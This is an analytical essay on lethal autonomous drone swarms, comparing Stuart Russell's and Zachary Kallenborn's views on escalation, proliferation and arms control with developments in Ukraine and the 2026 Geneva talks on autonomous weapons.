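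Kallenborn concludes that swarms would work poorly as strategic deterrents, the role nuclear weapons play when a state threatens retaliation to prevent an attack. A deterrent has to be reliable, and an enemy that expects to jam or shoot down most of a swarm may not be deterred by it. But he also finds that swarms could be highly effective at killing infantry and civilians, who have little or no protection. If both findings are right, swarms would be most useful against people who cannot defend themselves and would do little to prevent war between well-armed states.

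### Escalation

Both speakers also worried about unintended wars. During the Cold War, false alarms several times brought the Soviet Union close to launching nuclear missiles, and Russell credited human judgement with preventing a launch. Autonomous weapons could attack so fast that a country might lose most of its installations before anyone had woken the person in charge. This speed tempts countries to automate their response. But an automated defence will also respond to things that only look like attacks. Its response will be a real attack, and the other side's machines will then respond to that.

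Scharre raised a similar fear in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he discussed a possible "flash war" in which machines interact too quickly for people to keep control. Russell said the US military had expressed the same concern, and that an article by Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US general, described it as an area where everyone wanted safeguards.

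Two major powers could create this danger with a modest number of expensive systems, even if cheap drones never spread widely. It therefore fits poorly with Russell's ranking, although he explained it better than anyone else in the episode.

Kallenborn, whose examples were less about speed, said a malfunctioning swarm might kill a political leader and start a war, much as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand led to the First World War. He had also seen reports, which he wasn't sure were true, that Turkish personnel flew Azerbaijan's drones in its war with Armenia. If they did, an Armenian strike on the control station could have drawn Turkey into the war. Keeping people in control may therefore create its own risk, because the operators become targets and may be in another country or the attacker's homeland.

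Perry suggested that countries would go to war more readily if they were risking machines instead of soldiers. Kallenborn had never found this argument persuasive and mentioned a recent study in which states with drones tended to use them carefully. Russell thought it too simple because war is a matter of degree. Without drones, he said, the United States would not have been fighting in Pakistan at all, but the fighting had stayed at a low level for years. His example partly supports Perry's suggestion, since drones made it easier to start fighting. Those drones were also piloted, and states may be less able to limit a conflict if the weapons choose their own targets.

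### The forecasts and the record since 2021

Russell forecast that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with the right scientists, would produce mass swarm weapons in "less than two years." The largest demonstration he could recall involved about 250 drones. He was confident partly because AI had beaten professional players at the video games *Dota* and *StarCraft*. He said these systems managed hundreds of thousands of units, but a *Dota* team has five heroes and a *StarCraft II* army has a few hundred units at most. Players in these games also get accurate information and don't have their communications jammed.

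The first apparent test came within two weeks of the episode, when a UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had used Kargu drones and other loitering munitions against retreating troops the year before. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not describe a swarm or establish that any of the weapons had chosen a human target, and Longreads points out that it is difficult to prove no human was in the loop.

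Kallenborn found that nobody had used a true drone swarm in an attack. That finding became outdated in May 2021, when Israel used a swarm over Gaza. But the swarm only located targets for other weapons, so it was far from being an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS).

The war in Ukraine has tested the forecasts on a much larger scale, and Scharre's doubts about mass production now look mistaken, at least for drones in general. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones. It also describes nightly attacks meant to saturate Ukraine's defences with cheap drones. Neither is evidence of swarming, because the production figure covers drones of all kinds, including piloted ones, and the nightly attacks use drones en masse.

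The same caution applies to ground robots. Ukraine's completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Farrell's (2026) *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. That total includes deliveries and evacuations and doesn't show how many robots had a remote driver. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes the account to Russian sources. The assault fits Russell's prediction of battlefields almost empty of people, but there is no evidence that the 28 robots coordinated with each other or chose their own targets.

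Coordination seems to have advanced more slowly than production. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) describes a system, presented as new, that lets one operator manage a group of unarmed cargo drones. It doubled one battalion's deliveries within a month. The software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the drones fly most of the way without satellite navigation, but the operator must still take manual control of each one for the last few minutes.

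Autonomous targeting is further along. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Kryzhanivska also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours and believes that Russia is using the city to calibrate their guidance. Kryzhanivska reports no evidence that these drones worked together as a swarm. They are still closer to what Russell feared than anything he could cite in 2021, because his argument from scale does not require the weapons to communicate.

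Almost six years after the episode, no government is publicly known to have fielded a swarm of thousands that hunts people as a single unit. Russell's two-year estimate assumed a crash programme, which nobody has publicly undertaken, so this doesn't refute it. The American Replicator initiative aims to deploy thousands of drones, but they would not necessarily operate as a swarm. Even so, Russia and Ukraine have had strong reasons to build a swarm and still rely heavily on pilots, which suggests that swarms are harder to build, or less useful, than Russell implied. A sceptic made this argument in a 2020 comment on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, saying that nobody seemed to be publicly developing the film's drones three years after its release.

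Choussat (2026) argues that armies still need human pilots because a battlefield drone has to tell enemies from friends, see through camouflage and avoid defences, and that indiscriminate killing is easier to automate. If so, the lack of autonomous swarms at the front is only weak evidence about attacks on civilians, because an attacker who doesn't care who dies doesn't need the hardest part of the software. Russell's case of killing one ethnic group would be harder to automate than indiscriminate killing but easier than combat, since the weapon has to select people but not distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

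Defences have improved as well. A Ukrainian laser has shot down a jet-powered Russian drone, according to Kryzhanivska, whose newsletter also reported in October that Ukraine's largest private delivery company was shooting down Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Scharre was right that countermeasures would not be hypothetical. But Ukraine has not found air defence easy if it needs a delivery company's help. A Shahed is also about as long as a small car, so shooting one down is a poor test of whether a city could stop thousands of palm-sized drones.

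## What arms control should restrict first

In the Future of Life Institute episode, Russell suggested a fallback in case the United States and Russia blocked a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The major powers could do as they liked with autonomous tanks and submarines, and states would prohibit only weapons below a certain size, for which he floated a payload threshold of 5 or 20 kilograms. The limit follows from his ranking of the risks, since he expected small weapons to spread like rifles. He also thought the major powers had selfish reasons to accept it, because they wouldn't want to face such weapons on the battlefield or in their own cities.

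### A ban below a certain size

A 20-kilogram limit would separate the weapons discussed in the episode roughly as Russell wanted. An autonomous Kargu would be illegal because the whole drone weighs 7.7 kilograms. The Harop's warhead weighs about 23 kilograms, so it would stay legal even without an operator. But either limit would leave a gap by allowing an autonomous version of the Shahed, which has a warhead of about 50 kilograms and has been used to attack Ukrainian cities.

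A manufacturer could get around the limit by building heavier drones, but these cost more and need more people to launch them. This would still keep the number of drones down, which is the purpose of the rule. Kallenborn's threshold of 1,000 drones lacks this advantage, because a swarm of 999 costs no more per drone.

Russell's precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles that weighed less than 400 grams. He remembered the limit as applying to the explosive alone, but the mistake doesn't weaken his argument, since either version forbids exploding bullets and permits large artillery shells. If anything, the real rule is a better model for drones, because an inspector can weigh a whole drone, whereas its payload depends on what the owner attaches later.

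The Declaration's signatories wanted to spare soldiers pointless suffering, not to stop a weapon from spreading, and its later history gives his argument less support. Air forces later adopted explosive cannon shells lighter than 400 grams to use against aircraft, and other states came to accept them. The surviving prohibition mainly concerns firing exploding bullets at people. The rule about human targets has lasted better than the weight limit, which suggests that a treaty on drones should also restrict what they may attack.

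Kallenborn agreed with the fallback but wanted states to consider more than the risk of spread. He would first restrict drone swarms and autonomous weapons linked to CBRN weapons, and he had already argued for a partial ban in *Foreign Policy* in 2020. His list would cover a swarm of robotic ships, which Russell's limit would allow, but not a hundred thousand small drones hunting people separately, unless states agreed to treat them as a swarm.

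He also argued for restrictions on military grounds, saying that cheap drones threaten the expensive ships and fighters the United States depends on. This could persuade the Pentagon, but it gives weaker countries a reason to refuse restrictions, since cheap drones may be their best way to counter an expensive air force.

### Buyers, factories and police

To keep swarms from terrorists, Kallenborn proposed extending UN Security Council Resolution 1540 to cover them. The 2004 resolution requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. (Kallenborn, who said he was no expert on it, also included radiological weapons, which the resolution does not name.) The resolution already covers unmanned systems specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so the change would mainly affect swarms armed with bullets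 or explosives.

This is probably the speakers' most achievable idea. The Security Council can bind all UN members without waiting for ratification. Russia and the United States can both veto a change, but this one would not require them to give up any of their own weapons. For the same reason, it would do nothing about a government that used a swarm against its own population.

Kallenborn thought the WMD label would help by connecting swarms with existing controls, and he argued in his study that it could justify new treaties. The label may matter less for prosecuting terrorists. He noted that American terrorism law defines WMD much more broadly than the military does and includes explosives, so prosecutors could probably use it against someone who attacked people with a few armed drones.

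Russell wanted industry controls on the physical parts of autonomous weapons, modelled on those for chemical weapons. He said the reactions needed to make chemical weapons are simple enough for a high-school classroom, yet the weapons have not spread widely. He credited stigma, strict national laws and a treaty that involves industry in monitoring the chemicals used to make them. Suppliers have to vet buyers of listed chemicals, account for the quantities and check that buyers do not divert the chemicals.

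Russell didn't think governments could do much about the software, because people will write it and it will get out. Hardware is easier to control at the scale he worried about. An order for 100,000 drones needs a factory, suppliers and a buyer with money, and a government can look for all three. He pointed out that even the Syrian government had to set up shell companies to obtain materials for its chemical weapons. Controls therefore make a large programme harder, but a determined state can get around them.

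Civilian uses complicate restrictions on drones, but governments manage to control large purchases of many chemicals that also have civilian uses, including the chlorine in swimming pools. Drones are harder to control because a consumer drone is already most of the weapon, while a chemical precursor has to react before it can hurt anyone. Russell mentioned a commercial drone that follows and films its owner. Regulators couldn't vet every hobbyist, so they would have to concentrate on bulk orders and on warheads, which have few civilian buyers. Even that has become harder since 2021, because both sides in the war in Ukraine may have large numbers of drones left to sell when it ends.

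Kallenborn put more weight on intelligence and policing. He regards drone terrorism as like any other terrorism, and a group that plans it still needs money, recruits and people willing to kill. Such groups also have ordinary weaknesses, and he recalled an al-Qaeda member who testified against the organisation because it wouldn't pay for his wife's caesarean. Good police work could prevent many of the smaller attacks that Russell thought no treaty would stop, but it cannot do much about a hostile army.

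### Checking that a person is in control

A ban on autonomous weapons that permits human-controlled ones needs a way to tell them apart. Russell thought inspectors could in principle verify a weapon's software, but he called the idea a non-starter because the weapon's owner could change the software afterwards. He would not be happy with any treaty that allowed weapons that a software update could make autonomous. This objection is a serious problem for his own size limit, which would still permit small drones with human pilots.

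Russell proposed two minimum requirements. One is to physically separate the firing circuits from all onboard computing. A drone could still navigate and process images by itself, but only a remote signal could fire the weapon. Russell acknowledged that the owner could cheat by having an AI system at the base send the signal instead of a person. The attack would then be slower and easier to jam, because every drone would still need a working radio link.

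Armies want autonomy largely because of jamming. Kallenborn said earlier in the episode that a drone that doesn't need a signal isn't affected by losing one. Russell's rule would deny armies a feature they have a strong military reason to add, and an army losing its drones to jammers would be tempted to reconnect the circuits. Inspectors could check at a factory that the circuits are separate, but they could hardly do so at the front.

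Russell would also require a fixed ratio of human control stations to weapons. Suppose a country has 10,000 drones and 100 stations, and the operator at each station can properly approve attacks by ten drones at a time. The operators can then control 1,000 drones at once. If all 10,000 attack together, at least 9,000 do so without real-time human approval.

However, many small attack drones fly only once. If each station flies one drone at a time, ten times a day, the 100 stations will use up all 10,000 in ten days with a person approving every strike. An army that fights with piloted, single-use drones would be expected to have a large stockpile for each station. Russell's own example was more extreme, with a couple of hundred million weapons and five stations. At ten flights a day each, those stations would need about 11,000 years to use them all. The ratio is useful for identifying a case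 that extreme, but not for deciding a moderate one. A country could also build extra stations that nobody staffs.

Kallenborn was more optimistic, at least about swarms. Attackers expect to lose many of the drones in a swarm, so investigators would have plenty of wreckage to examine. And since no one can direct thousands of drones at once, an observer who sees them flying together can infer a high degree of autonomy, probably including the choice of targets. (He had a third reason but couldn't remember it.)

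Wreckage could show what a drone was able to do, but it may not show whether a person approved a particular strike or who launched the attack. As Russell said, a mortar bomb made in Vietnam doesn't mean that the Vietnamese fired it. Kallenborn's inference from numbers can also fail, because people can choose 1,000 fixed targets in advance and program a drone to fly to each. By his own definition, those would be drones en masse. The inference is much stronger if the drones chase people who are moving.

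Both of Kallenborn's methods work only after an attack. He thought this was often sufficient, and noted that governments punished Syria for using sarin rather than for what inspectors found in its factories. But American strikes in 2017 did not prevent the chemical attack that led to more strikes in 2018. Kallenborn also conceded that the threat of punishment would probably matter little in a war between two major powers, because they would already be fighting each other.

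The treaty banning biological weapons has no verification system. Russell said that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing, and he accepted the American view that a treaty nobody can verify or enforce may not be in the United States' interest. But he also said that biological weapons had not spread widely, despite the lack of verification. These remarks suggest that an unverified ban might work fairly well against the spread of cheap weapons, which was his main worry, but badly against secret programmes in powerful states.

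### Banning a weapon before its use

Kallenborn observed that bans have typically come after armies have used a weapon widely. During the recording, an arms control expert emailed him to ask whether drone swarms were much of a concern, given that nobody had used them. Kallenborn thought fear could help because it makes people pay attention to a threat and act on it, and he valued *Slaughterbots* for this reason.

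Russell replied that governments had regulated biological weapons pre-emptively. He admitted that there had been scattered uses, but said the weapons under development were meant to cause global pandemics, and states had not waited for one. Blinding lasers are a clearer example, because states banned them in 1995 before any army had used them widely. The 1868 Declaration, Russell's precedent for limits based on size, may also count, since Russia proposed it after developing an exploding bullet that it did not want to use or see others use. In both cases, though, armies had other ways to do the same job. Armies badly want a weapon that still works when its radio link fails, and autonomous drones provide one.

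It is probably too late to restrict individual autonomous weapons before they are used. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, mentions reports of civilian deaths linked to their use in Ukraine. A ban on armed, fully autonomous swarms could still come before any known use.

### The Geneva talks of 2026

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. They have not adopted either speaker's order of priorities. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the convention's group of governmental experts, does not mention swarms, size limits or WMD. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, did not mention them either when he outlined the final text, which the experts adopted on 4 September 2026. His outline, in the transcript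 of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covers a description of the weapons, existing law, human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability.

The December 2025 draft addresses scale indirectly, by advising states to limit the operation's targets, duration and area, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. The effect of this last limit would depend on what counts as a system. The draft's definition allows one system to contain several weapons, so a true swarm might face a single limit for the whole group. However, a hundred thousand separate drones could each attack once without exceeding a limit of one attack per system.

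The same draft included a provision that states refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. This was the closest it came to Russell's controls on industry. In den Bosch removed what appears to be the same provision the day before the group finished. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria regretted the loss of the text on manufacturing, and Armenia would have liked the draft to cover the transfer and diversion of weapons.

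The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its priorities on what a weapon targets. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supports a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and asks states to add a ban on those that target people. Under its proposal, all other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day would be off limits, because it might be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. That rule would have barred an autonomous weapon from attacking the bus in Nagorno-Karabakh, but not a Harop with an operator.

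| Weapon | Russell's size limit | Kallenborn's priorities | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 small drones hunting people separately | Banned | Not clearly covered | Banned |
| One large drone that hunts people | Allowed | Not a priority | Banned |
| Swarm of robotic tanks that attacks only tanks | Allowed | Restricted | Allowed if predictable |
| Autonomous control of nuclear weapons | Not covered | Restricted | No specific rule |

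The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people covers Russell's worst case better than his own fallback does, because a manufacturer couldn't avoid it by building a bigger drone. The ICRC also shares his worry that such weapons would reach criminals and terrorists. Some governments have supported the idea for years. Human Rights Watch (2021) lists ten delegations, including Argentina and the Philippines, that wanted to prohibit anti-personnel and unpredictable autonomous weapons. But the draft that the experts' chair circulated in July 2026 didn't ban targeting people, and it left out the limit to targets that are military by nature, which earlier versions had included.

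Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. Løvold, who writes for a group that advocates a treaty, reported that the proposal contained no specific prohibitions of its own and would have built on the experts' text. Peru's ambassador suggested a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028.

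Russia opposed any new restrictions. Its delegate said in September that existing law was sufficient, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines and that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. On 21 November, the conference gave a group of experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that states did not commit to binding rules.

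A lack of public concern doesn't explain this result, since 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty in a poll for the Future of Life Institute. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted at the UN on 29 October to move towards negotiations and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Kallenborn's fear may have helped to win over most governments, but under the consensus rule a single government can still block a treaty.

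The talks also cast doubt on Russell's fallback, a ban covering fewer weapons, which he assumed the major powers might accept. In 2026 Russia and the United States objected to any binding rules. Nobody tested support for a ban on small weapons alone, so they might still prefer it to a broader one. The other states could go ahead without them. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counts 66 parties to the convention that are ready to negotiate on the experts' text, one more than the majority needed to call a negotiating conference. But a treaty without the major powers would leave out some of the largest manufacturers, and Russell's controls on industry depend on manufacturers taking part.
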